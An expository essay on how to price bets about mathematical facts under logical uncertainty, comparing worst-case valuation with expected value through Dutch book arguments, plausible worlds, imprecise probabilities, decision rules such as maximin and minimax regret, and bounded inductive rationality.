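# Worst-case and expected-value valuation of bets under logical uncertainty

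## Bets on mathematical facts and what a limited reasoner can rule out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth is fixed by mathematics but which a reasoner has not worked out. For example, someone may know a computer program line by line and still not know what it outputs. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein introduced the subject with this example in the paper behind *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The uncertainty matters when a reasoner must decide how much to pay for a bet, meaning a contract whose payoff depends on the truth of one or more sentences. One approach values the bet by the least it could pay. Another takes a probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs, and some theories use both.

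*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a ticket that pays the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and a certain payment of 0.6. Computing the digit is very likely infeasible. Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, is little help here because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The digit is a consequence of the definition of π, so the theory's only advice is to compute it, then take the ticket if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0.

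Oesterheld and colleagues think it is rational to take the 0.6 if no feasible computation predicts such digits better than chance. This condition is an assumption, and in 2023 they did not know whether anyone can guess the n-th digit better than chance in less than roughly the time it takes to count to n. Their theory requires only that a reasoner learn to make this kind of choice over a long run of similar problems.

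*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π, from uncertainty about an unseen coin toss. Suppose you know a computer's algorithm but are unsure of its output. This may be because a hidden coin toss set its input, or because you have not done the calculation (perhaps it checks whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even). You can work out the digit by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed.

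The ordinary laws of probability leave no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be a true statement about a digit of π. Since every statement implies a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

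### Two meanings of "consistent"

The following definitions, used to specify what a limited reasoner can rule out, follow Garrabrant and colleagues. A sentence is a statement in a formal language such as that of arithmetic. Examples are "1 + 1 = 2" and "P = NP", the open conjecture that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Longer sentences are built from atoms using "and", "or" and "not". A sentence that begins "there is a number x such that" counts as a single atom, however complex the rest of it is. A world is any assignment of true or false to every sentence, even an inconsistent one. D is the finite set of sentences that the reasoner has proved so far, and it grows from day to day.

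A bet has the form c + a₁φ₁ + … + aₖφₖ, where c is a fixed sum of money and each aᵢ is the number of shares held in the sentence φᵢ. A share is worth 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A negative aᵢ means that the holder has sold shares. Substituting a world's truth values for the sentences gives what the bet pays in that world. The π ticket is one share of "the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1".

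A world can be "consistent" in two senses. In the first, it is consistent with the full axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This means that no contradiction follows from the axioms together with the truth values in the world. All such worlds agree on every sentence that the axioms prove or refute. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes this point using models, the structures in which the axioms hold. A provable sentence is true in every model, so a probability distribution over models cannot represent any uncertainty about the digits of π.

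In every world of this kind the ticket pays the actual digit, so its minimum, average and maximum payoffs all equal its true payoff. The two schools could therefore disagree only about independent sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. But a limited reasoner cannot identify these worlds, because it would first have to settle every provable sentence.

A world may instead be consistent only with D, the set of statements the reasoner has proved so far. Such a world is called plausible if it makes everything in D true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, D on day n holds all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. A proof that settles the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π is presumably far longer than any n within reach, so the digit is 1 in some plausible worlds and 0 in others. One of these two groups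 contradicts the axioms, but its worlds still count as plausible because D is finite. The axioms are infinite in number, counting every instance of every scheme, so a world can violate an instance that nobody has yet written down. A reasoner can at least check a finite piece of a world against a finite D, though this may take a lot of computation. All the practical disagreement about how to value a bet concerns these plausible worlds.

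### Three values for one bet

W(B) denotes what a bet B pays in world W. The worst-case value of B is the smallest W(B) among the plausible worlds, and the best-case value is the largest. The expected value also requires a probability p(W) for each plausible world, and equals the sum of p(W) × W(B) over all of them. There are infinitely many worlds, but a bet on k sentences has at most 2ᵏ different payoffs, so grouping the worlds that agree on those sentences makes the sum finite.

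The expected value always lies between the worst-case and best-case values. Let m be the worst-case value. The bet pays at least m in every plausible world, so the expected value, which is the sum of p(W) × W(B), is at least the sum of p(W) × m. That sum is m, because the probabilities add up to 1. The same argument with the best-case value gives the upper limit. The expected value equals m only if all the probability is on worlds where the bet pays m. So a reasoner who uses the worst case never values a bet more highly than one who uses expected value, whatever probabilities the second reasoner assigns.

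The π ticket is worth 0 in the worst case and 1 in the best case, and with even probabilities its expected value is 0.5. The worst-case and expected-value schools both prefer the certain 0.6, so the original choice does not distinguish them. If the certain sum is lowered to 0.4, the worst-case school still takes it, because 0.4 is more than 0, but the expected-value school takes the ticket, because 0.4 is less than 0.5.

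An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how a proof changes these numbers. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. The bet is −5 + 10φ + 10ψ.

| φ | ψ | Net payoff | Plausible after a proof of "φ or ψ"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $15 | yes |
| true | false | $5 | yes |
| false | true | $5 | yes |
| false | false | −$5 | no |

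At first all four rows are plausible. The worst-case value is −$5 and the best-case value is $15. If the trader's probabilities match the prices, the expected value is −5 + 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 = 0, as it is for any purchase at such prices. Now suppose that "φ or ψ" enters D, although neither φ nor ψ has. The last row drops out, and the worst-case value rises from −$5 to $5. The expected value must now be at least $5 as well. The probabilities of φ and ψ must add up to at least 1, because at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the trader can no longer keep the old probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3.

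### The Dutch book argument and its demand for omniscience

A reasoner who went on selling φ and ψ at 20 and 30 cents after that proof would be certain to lose money. A set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own prices, but together lose money in every world, is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example, in which an agent believes both S and not-S to degree 0.51. She pays 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $1.02 to get $1.

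The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti originated the classic argument from such cases, that someone can make a Dutch book against you if your prices break the laws of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can do this if your prices obey those laws. Prices that allow no Dutch book are called coherent.

Whether a bet loses in every world depends on which worlds are counted. The classic argument counts only logically possible worlds, so coherence requires logical omniscience. Suppose a reasoner prices the π sentence at 50 cents. If the digit is 1, it is 1 in every world consistent with the axioms, and a bookie who buys the sentence for 50 cents collects $1 in all of them. If the digit is 0, the bookie sells instead. A single bet guarantees the reasoner a loss, and the only safe price is $1 if the digit is 1 and $0 if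 it is 0. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. A better algorithm for computing probabilities would not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so there is always some Dutch book for a better-informed opponent to find.

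The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that the standard also has an odd side effect. Suppose an agent must post odds on a sentence she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. If she posts 0.5, a Dutch book against her is sure to exist, but if she guesses 0 or 1, she may hit the correct value and avoid one. So she may do better to guess, even when 0.5 reflects her evidence. That seems a good reason to doubt the standard rather than the agent.

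The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in 1967, which Pettigrew (2020) develops in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. The remedy is to change the set of worlds, so that a loss counts against a reasoner if it occurs in every world that she has not yet ruled out by her own thinking and observation. De Finetti's mathematics still applies, and prices are coherent over a set of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds. A price of 0.5 for the π sentence is therefore coherent over the plausible worlds, since it is an even average of 1 and 0.

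Which prices for bets are coherent depends on which worlds are counted as possible. Pettigrew imagines someone with opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". If she has not noticed this, all eight combinations of truth values count as possible worlds, and any prices are coherent, even a lower price for C than for A. Once she notices it, she can rule out four of the eight worlds. A bet on C must then cost at least as much as a bet on either A or B, and no more than the two together. If she also learns that A and B exclude each other, she can rule out one more world, and the price of C must equal the sum of the prices of A and B.

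In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella also find that, in general, if worlds need not obey logic at all, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can sum to more or less than 1. The only constraint is that each probability lies between 0 and 1.

Plausible worlds avoid this because they keep the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But keeping those rules still requires the reasoner to have some logical omniscience. Pettigrew describes a first-year logic student drawing up the truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. She is surely not irrational to have doubts before she fills in the last row. Yet the law is true in every plausible world, so a reasoner who fits the definition must be certain of it from the start. The idealisation seems harmless enough for remote digits of π, since finding them takes a very long computation rather than a four-row table.

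### A false statement that seems to be worth any sum

Another obstacle to giving positive probability to a mathematical falsehood is that doing so seems to make a bet worth any sum at all. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives a version in which someone is asked to bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) and gives each answer a probability of one half. One of the two answers, Q, is false. By the principle of explosion, a false mathematical statement implies everything, so Q implies that the bettor will win $1 billion. Since Q has probability one half, the bet would then be worth at least $500 million, and the same reasoning would work for any other sum.

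The mistake is in the inference from Q to the payout. Let R be the sentence "the bettor wins $1 billion". Q and R are separate atoms, so as long as D contains nothing that connects them, there are plausible worlds in which Q is true and R is false, and the reasoner can assign all of Q's probability to those worlds. The principle of explosion doesn't rule them out, because each world makes every sentence either true or false and never both, so it contains no contradiction from which R would follow.

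"If Q, then R" is a truth of logic and arithmetic only because Q is false, so a reasoner who has not refuted Q cannot use it. The principle of explosion would also give "if Q, then not R". Once D contains both, no plausible world makes Q true, and Q's probability is zero. The bettor therefore cannot assign Q a probability of one half and have the unlimited implications on the same day.

The earlier argument from "1 + 1 = 2" to certainty about a digit fails in the same way, because until the reasoner proves φ, there are plausible worlds in which 1 + 1 = 2 and φ is false. But treating sentences as separate atoms constrains the reasoner's probabilities very little. A probability of 0.9 that the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1 is as coherent over the plausible worlds as a probability of 0.5, so a reasoner who wants to use expected value needs a reason other than coherence to prefer 0.5.

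## The case for valuing a bet by its worst case

Coherence lets a reasoner assign any probability to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π being 1. The reasoner can avoid choosing a probability by paying for a bet only what it is certain to return. The value of a bet is then the highest price at which the reasoner can buy it without losing money in any plausible world.

The highest price a reasoner can pay for a bet B without losing in any plausible world is m, the bet's smallest payoff across those worlds. If the reasoner pays a, it ends up with W(B) − a in world W, where W(B) is the bet's payoff in that world. This amount is at least zero in every plausible world exactly when a is no larger than m.

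Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2006), in *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles*, derive buying prices from rules about which bets a person should accept. A bet that cannot lose is acceptable, and so are any two acceptable bets taken together and any positive multiple of an acceptable bet. The value of a bet is the most the person will pay for it. The rules never require anyone to accept a bet that might lose, so a person who accepts only what the rules require values a bet at its lowest payoff, m. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, describe a gambler, Alice, who behaves this way because she knows nothing about the coin she is betting on, a state they call complete ignorance.

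The worst-case value m is also the smallest expected value over all probability distributions on the plausible worlds, because the expected value is never below m and equals m when all the probability is on worlds where the bet pays m. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, give this as the right model for someone who knows only that the outcome lies in a certain set. The smallest expected value over a set of distributions is called a lower expectation, or lower prevision. A worst-case reasoner can therefore be thought of as using no probabilities, or as not having ruled out any distribution on the plausible worlds.

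The earlier bet −5 + 10φ + 10ψ has expected value 15p + 5q − 5r, where p is the probability that both sentences are true, q that exactly one is, and r that neither is. With no restriction on these probabilities, the expected value can be as low as −5, when r is 1. A proof of "φ or ψ" forces r to be 0, which raises the minimum to 5. These minimums are the bet's worst-case values before and after the proof.

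### From Boole's bounds to separate buying and selling prices

The nineteenth-century logician George Boole studied what the probabilities of some sentences imply about the probability of another. If φ has probability 0.7 and ψ has probability 0.6, then "φ and ψ" has a probability of at most 0.6 and at least 0.3. The lower bound holds because φ is false with probability 0.3 and ψ with probability 0.4, which leaves at least 0.3 for the worlds where both are true. In general, the probability of "φ and ψ" lies between max(0, P(φ) + P(ψ) − 1) and the smaller of P(φ) and P(ψ). Salako (2025) explains in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* that nobody can tighten such bounds without more information, and that Theodore Hailperin later used linear programming to extend them to every combination of sentences. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under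 linear constraints.

*A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) works through a case with three premises. A has probability 0.9, "if A then B" has 0.8 and "if B then C" has 0.4, where "if A then B" means only that A is false or B is true. The unknowns are the probabilities of the eight ways of making A, B and C true or false. The smallest possible probability of C is 0.1 and the largest is 0.4. The upper limit holds because "if B then C" is true whenever C is, so C is at most as probable. The lower limit holds because the three premises are false with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. All three are therefore true with probability at least 0.1, and C follows from them.

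The lower limit is also a safe buying price. Suppose a reasoner sells a share of each premise for its probability, collecting $2.10, and buys a share of C for 10 cents, leaving it with $2. If C is true, it receives $1 and owes at most $3. If C is false, at least one premise is false, so it owes at most $2. It cannot lose money either way. If nobody will buy the premises, the highest safe price for C falls to zero.

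Bruno de Finetti proved a general result of this kind, which he called the Fundamental Theorem of Probability. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) describes it as de Finetti's main contribution to Boole's problem. But de Finetti also required people to name a single price for each bet, at which they would either buy or sell. *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* (Wheeler) traces how later writers dropped this requirement. C. A. B. Smith in 1961, and Peter Williams independently in the 1970s, let a person name different prices for buying and selling. Someone might pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth €1 if a sentence is true, sell it for 70 cents or more, and not be obliged to trade at prices in between.

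Peter Walley developed this into a full theory in 1991. It aims, as Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, puts it, to unify the many mathematical accounts of uncertainty. Walley calls buying prices coherent if they meet three conditions:

- The price of a bet is never below its smallest payoff.
- The price of two bets together is at least the sum of their separate prices.
- Multiplying a bet by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number.

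Worst-case values meet all three conditions, and they are the lowest prices that do. The corresponding selling price is the best-case value, since anyone who sells a share of an unresolved sentence for less than $1 might lose money. Expected values also meet the conditions, but they satisfy the second with exact equality.

### Packages worth more than their parts

That second condition allows a package to be worth more than the sum of its parts. A share of an unresolved sentence φ has a worst-case value of $0, and so does a share of not-φ. But each share pays $1 in the plausible worlds where the other pays nothing, so the pair pays $1 in every plausible world and is worth $1. Expected-value valuation does not allow this, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

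Likewise, after the reasoner proves "φ or ψ", the portfolio of 10 shares of φ and 10 shares of ψ has a worst-case value of $10, although the shares of either sentence alone still have a worst-case value of 0. In the example of Garrabrant and colleagues, neither φ nor ψ is provable, so a share of either by itself will have a worst-case value of 0 however many theorems the reasoner proves.

A worst-case reasoner cannot price a bet without knowing what else it owns. If it owns nothing, it will not pay anything for a share of φ. If it already owns a share of not-φ, it can safely pay up to $1, because the purchase raises the guaranteed value of its holdings from $0 to $1. An expected-value reasoner that assigns φ a probability of 0.5 pays up to 50 cents in both situations.

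This creates a difficulty when offers come one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a pair of bets that the philosopher Adam Elga used against imprecise probabilities in general. The bets are on a coin of unknown bias, but they could equally be on a remote digit of π. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has a worst-case value of −10, so a worst-case reasoner who considers each offer separately refuses both and misses the certain gain of 5 from taking them together.

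A reasoner that knows from the start that both offers are coming can treat "accept both" as one option, worth 5, and take it. So the example counts more against valuing bets separately than against valuing them by their worst case. But a reasoner that doesn't know what offers are coming still has no way to collect the 5. Wheeler accepts this consequence, holding that anyone with separate buying and selling prices must avoid a sure loss but may pass up a sure gain.

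### No prior, and no need to trust the seller

A worst-case reasoner doesn't need a prior, which is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before looking at the evidence. This is an advantage when no prior is clearly the right one. Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability you gave to the next object being toothpaste would seem arbitrary.

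Even a uniform spread of probability does not give a unique answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jacob Chandler with an argument from quantities that can be described in two equivalent ways. A mathematical version might involve a reasoner who knows only that a long computation will output a number x between 1 and 2. If the reasoner spreads its probability uniformly over x, the probability that x is at most 1.5 is 1/2. If it instead spreads its probability uniformly over 1/x, which lies between 0.5 and 1, the probability is 2/3, because x is at most 1.5 exactly when 1/x is at least 2/3. The worst-case value of a bet on "x is at most 1.5" is 0 under either description.

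Defenders of a single prior can answer with William James's view that people may believe what they like so long as it fits their evidence, which would make an arbitrary choice of prior no fault. They can also say that assigning a probability of one half is a way of suspending judgement. But someone with a single probability is always willing to take one side of a bet, because if a bet has expected value e, the opposite bet has expected value −e, and at least one of these is not negative. A reasoner who gives P = NP a probability of one half must be ready to buy a share at 49 cents and to sell one at 51, which is strange for someone with no opinion. The argument seems weaker for the digits of π, where the reasoner can count how often each digit has come up so far.

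If everything in D is true, a bet also pays at least its worst-case value whatever the seller knows, because the world that gives every sentence its actual truth value is one of the plausible worlds. Suppose a seller has computed the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π and will offer the ticket for 40 cents only if the digit is 0. A buyer who assigns probability one half to each possible digit expects to make 10 cents but is certain to lose 40.

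This buyer could treat the offer itself as evidence and lower the probability. According to the encyclopedia, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein use this kind of suspicion to explain why many people in experiments avoid bets with unknown odds. But the buyer then needs a probability that the seller is well informed, and may have little to base it on.

Separate prices also protect the reasoner from the bookie who knows the digit and can exploit anyone willing to buy or sell the π sentence at 50 cents. A worst-case reasoner buys at 0 and sells at $1, so the bookie can't make money from it. Nobody can combine bets into a Dutch book against it either, because each bet it accepts pays at least zero in every plausible world, and so does any sum of them. This protection is only as reliable as D. If the reasoner has accepted a faulty proof, the actual world may not be among its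 plausible worlds, and it can lose money.

### Choosing without probabilities

A reasoner can choose between options without probabilities by using any of several rules, only one of which is based on the worst case. The table shows four of these rules applied to the simplest case, a ticket that costs c and pays $1 if an unresolved sentence is true. Buying the ticket yields 1 − c if the sentence is true and −c if it is false, and refusing it yields 0.

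| Rule | What the reasoner does | When it buys the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Rejects any option that another dominates | If the ticket is free; no verdict for prices between 0 and $1 |
| Maximin | Picks the option with the highest worst-case value | Never at a price above 0 |
| Hurwicz's rule | Picks the highest weighted average of best and worst payoffs, with weight α on the best | At any price below α |
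| Minimax regret | Picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest | At any price below 0.5 |

Dominance is the safest of these rules, because switching from a dominated option to the one that dominates it cannot make the reasoner worse off in any plausible world. But it often leaves a choice undecided, such as the choice between the π ticket and a certain payment of 99 cents, because the ticket pays 1 cent more in some plausible worlds.

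Maximin does settle that choice, always in favour of the certain payment. But it ranks options only by their worst payoffs, so it selects a certain cent over a ticket that pays a million dollars if the digit is 1. Wheeler describes a sharper example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The options are a certain 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, and a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. If nothing is known about the event, both tickets have a worst-case value of 0, so maximin selects the 0.4. Yet whatever the probability of the event, at least one ticket has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so an expected-value reasoner would never take the 0.4.

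Allowing packages of tickets partly avoids this problem. If the reasoner can hold half of each ticket, that combination pays 0.5 in every plausible world, and maximin selects it over the 0.4. The example is therefore strongest when the reasoner must choose a single ticket.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a decision maker should value an option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. The weight α on the best payoff measures optimism, and a weight of 0 gives maximin. For the ticket, the average is α(1 − c) + (1 − α)(−c) = α − c, so the reasoner buys whenever the price c is below α. Unlike a probability, α is the same for every unresolved sentence, so the reasoner would pay as much for a ticket on one remote digit of π as for a ticket on a hundred remote digits all being 7.

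Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in the same year, is less pessimistic than maximin and needs no weight. An option's regret in a given world is the difference between its payoff there and the highest payoff available there. If the sentence is true, buying is best, and refusing has a regret of 1 − c. If it is false, refusing is best, and buying has a regret of c. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it favours buying when c is below 0.5. At a price of 40 cents, a reasoner who follows this rule buys the ticket, while a maximin reasoner would refuse it even at 1 cent.

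However, regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the reasoner can also choose a contract that gains 0.5 if the sentence is false and loses 1 if it is true. The best available payoff in the worlds where the sentence is false is then 0.5. At the price of 40 cents, the largest regret from buying the ticket rises to 0.9, while the largest regret from refusing everything is still 0.6. The reasoner does not choose the contract, because its largest regret is 1.6, but adding it as an option changes the decision from buying the ticket to refusing everything.

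Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret can also lead to sure losses when a reasoner considers offers one at a time. Suppose there are ten tickets, one for each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π, and the ticket with the correct digit pays $1. A reasoner who minimises regret on each offer separately will buy every ticket at 49 cents, spending $4.90 to get $1 back. A reasoner who follows Hurwicz's rule with α above 0.1 will also lose money by buying every ticket at any price between 10 cents and α dollars. If α is smaller, the seller needs more tickets to cause a sure loss. Either reasoner would refuse the ten tickets if they were offered as a single package at the same total price. Of the three rules, only maximin avoids the sure loss when offers are considered separately, because it never pays for any ticket.

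### Zero for every unresolved sentence

The main objection to the worst-case rule is that it assigns a value of zero to every ticket on a single sentence that the reasoner has not resolved. A ticket on "the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π is 7" is worth nothing under the rule, and so is a ticket on "the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π is not 7". Almost anyone would rather have the second ticket, which covers nine of the ten possible digits, but the rule gives the reasoner no reason to prefer either.

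Evidence short of proof doesn't change the bet's worst-case value. A prime number always passes a standard test for primes, while any other odd number passes each randomly chosen round with a probability of at most one quarter. Suppose that an enormous number passes 50 rounds, and that proving it prime would take too long. If the reasoner began with a probability of one half that the number is prime, the probability that it isn't should now be less than 1 in 10³⁰. But the worst-case value of a ticket on "this number is prime" is the smallest expected value over all probability distributions, and some of these begin with an extremely low probability. If the starting probability was 4⁻¹⁰⁰, and a number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of exactly one quarter, then the probability after 50 passes is still only about 4⁻⁵⁰. There is always a lower starting probability, so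 the ticket's worst-case value stays at zero. The encyclopedia calls this problem belief inertia and traces it at least to the philosopher Isaac Levi in 1980.

Walley was not troubled by it. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia, he calls such valuations "rather trivial models" and thinks this fitting, because complete ignorance is a rather trivial state. He adds that a reasoner who starts close to complete ignorance can still learn from evidence. On this view, the rule is right for a reasoner with no opinions, but few reasoners are in that position for long.

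A reasoner with opinions can add its own judgements, such as agreeing to pay 90 cents for the ticket on the prime number. This replaces the set of all distributions with a smaller credal set. The reasoner can also mix the two valuations. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) gives a formula that values a bet at (1 − δ) times its expected value plus δ times its worst-case value, where δ is between 0 and 1. With a probability of one half and δ = 0.2, the π ticket is worth 0.4.

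This answers the objection that every unresolved sentence must be worth nothing, but it weakens the original case for the rule. A reasoner that pays 90 cents for the ticket will lose the money if the number is not prime. It also has to explain why it chose 90 cents, just as an expected-value reasoner has to explain its prior.

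## The case for expected value

An expected-value reasoner has to explain where its probabilities come from, but those probabilities help it decide how much thought a bet is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem of how much to think in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In a passage that Hacking quotes, Savage points out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the standard theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asks whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" without leading to paradox.

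Suppose the reasoner is choosing between the π ticket and a certain 0.6, and someone offers to compute the digit first for a fee. With even probabilities, knowing the digit before choosing gives the reasoner 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.8 before the fee. Without the computation, the best it can expect is 0.6. So an expected-value reasoner will pay up to 0.2 for the computation. A worst-case reasoner will pay nothing, because if the digit is 0 it ends up with 0.6 minus the fee.

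### Probabilities without every consequence

Hacking's 1967 proposal permits the probability of one half used in this calculation. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describes the proposal as weakening two laws of probability. Under the weakened laws, you must be certain of a logical truth only if you know that it is a logical truth, and the probability of "A or B" must equal the probability of A plus the probability of B only if you know that A and B cannot both be true.

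Many defenders of the standard theory reply that it describes an ideally rational person, whom the rest of us approximate. Dogramaci thinks this confuses rationality with speed, because a norm such as "calculate faster" describes an ideal calculator, and there is no more reason to work out every consequence of your beliefs than to count the jellybeans in every jar. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he holds that people are required to believe a consequence only if it should interest them and is either simple or one they have recognised. The 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π interests someone betting on it, but it is not a simple consequence of anything she knows.

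Dogramaci, however, objects to stating the weaker theory in terms of the worlds a person thinks possible. He argues that such a theory requires nothing of anyone, because any logical truth might seem false to somebody. That conclusion seems hasty, because a person who has filled in the truth table for a sentence has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and must then be certain of it, even if nobody else must be. The objection also has less force against plausible worlds, because they always obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

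The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different complaint in *Logical omniscience*. He considers a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew how every piece could move, so it is hard to say what impossible situation he took to be possible. Schwarz thinks the player had all the information and failed to put it together. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, try to model this by giving one person several probability functions, each used in different choice situations. As her attention shifts, she gains access to new batches of obvious logical information, and she can maximise expected value with whichever function is in use.

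Schwarz's objection matters more for psychology than for the pricing of bets. To calculate what a ticket is worth, a reasoner needs only the possible payoffs and a weight for each. It can write down "the digit is 1" without imagining a universe in which π is different. But he is right that a probability of one half doesn't show how close the reasoner is to the answer, which might be one step or 10¹⁰⁰ steps away.

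### Which Dutch books still count

Hacking's weaker laws also change which Dutch books count against a reasoner. Suppose a reasoner gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so that "A and B" has probability 0.25. She sells a $1 ticket on not-A for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 25 cents. If A in fact implies B, exactly one of these tickets pays, and she is certain to lose 25 cents. But until she proves the implication, there are plausible worlds in which A is true and B is false, and in those worlds she keeps the 75 cents. A bookie who knows the implication has the same advantage over her as one who has looked inside a sealed box before betting on its contents.

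A bookie who knows no more than the agent can be sure of winning only if the agent's prices conflict with something she has proved. In Pettigrew's example, once she has proved that φ and ψ exclude each other, her price for "φ or ψ" must be the sum of her prices for φ and ψ.

Part of this rule depends on every bet being settled. Suppose a proof of "φ or ψ" might arrive without anyone ever learning which of the two is true. If she prices "φ or ψ" below the sum of her prices for φ and ψ, the bookie can profit by buying it from her and selling her φ and ψ, because whenever he has to pay on φ or ψ, he also collects on "φ or ψ". If she prices it above the sum, the reverse trade can fail, because she may collect on "φ or ψ" and never owe anything on φ or ψ separately. So her price for "φ or ψ" must be at least the sum, which is Walley's second condition for buying prices.

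The Dutch book argument gives little reason to prefer expected value, because worst-case prices protect equally well against Dutch books. The stronger argument for expected value compares how much each reasoner earns.

### Fair prices for a class of problems

Comparing earnings requires more than one mathematical sentence. MacFie (2017) explains in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that the best price for a single sentence is its truth value, 1 or 0, and some very short program prints the right one immediately, so a limit on computing time makes no difference. MacFie therefore assesses a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every question in a class, such as "is n prime?" for every n. The number represents the odds at which someone would accept a bet on either side.

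MacFie restricts the classes to questions that some algorithm can decide, so that each bet is eventually settled, and looks for the best rule that runs within a fixed time limit. Judging which rule is best requires a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is (x − 1)² if the sentence is true and x² if it is false, where x is the stated probability and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the sentence to degree y expects a score of y(1 − x)² + (1 − y)x², which is smallest when x = y. People therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold.

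If the rule is judged by its worst score on any question, the best choice is to answer 1/2 every time, unless the rule can solve the whole problem exactly. An answer of 1/2 always scores 0.25, while any other answer scores worse if it is on the wrong side of 1/2. MacFie considers this trivial and proposes judging a rule by its average score over the questions that come up in practice.

The difference can be large. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in 230 of the whole numbers below 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. If someone draws one of these numbers at random and there is no time to test it, an answer of 1/2 scores 0.25, while an answer of 1/230 scores about 0.004 on average. But an answer of 1/230 would score almost 1 if a hostile questioner asked only about primes.

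Even on average, prices computed with limited resources are not completely safe. MacFie cites a theorem about deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a given logical formula true. Unless P = NP, if the prices for these questions can be computed in polynomial time (a standard definition of efficient computation), traders who are also limited to polynomial time can make more than some fixed profit infinitely often.

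### Estimates, promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the fixed class of questions with a sequence of decisions. In each round, an agent chooses one of a finite number of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define a reward for the options the agent rejects, so it can cover offers that depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent tries to get the highest reward in the current round and ignores any effect on later ones.

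In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. The theory's first requirement is no overestimation. The average difference between estimate and reward (estimate minus reward), taken over all rounds so far, must not be above zero in the limit.

A hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option in each round and attaches a number to it, called its promise. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can run within a certain time limit. The agent is said to reject a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis's promise is higher than the agent's own estimate.

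The second requirement, coverage, is that if the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have a reason, which it can get only by testing the hypothesis. A test set is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended, and the hypothesis's record is the total reward minus the total promised reward over those rounds. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record in the rounds of rejection falls towards minus infinity. A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class.

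The coverage requirement forces the agent to raise its estimates to match any hypothesis whose promised rewards are borne out. The no-overestimation requirement limits those estimates, so the agent must also earn as much as it estimates.

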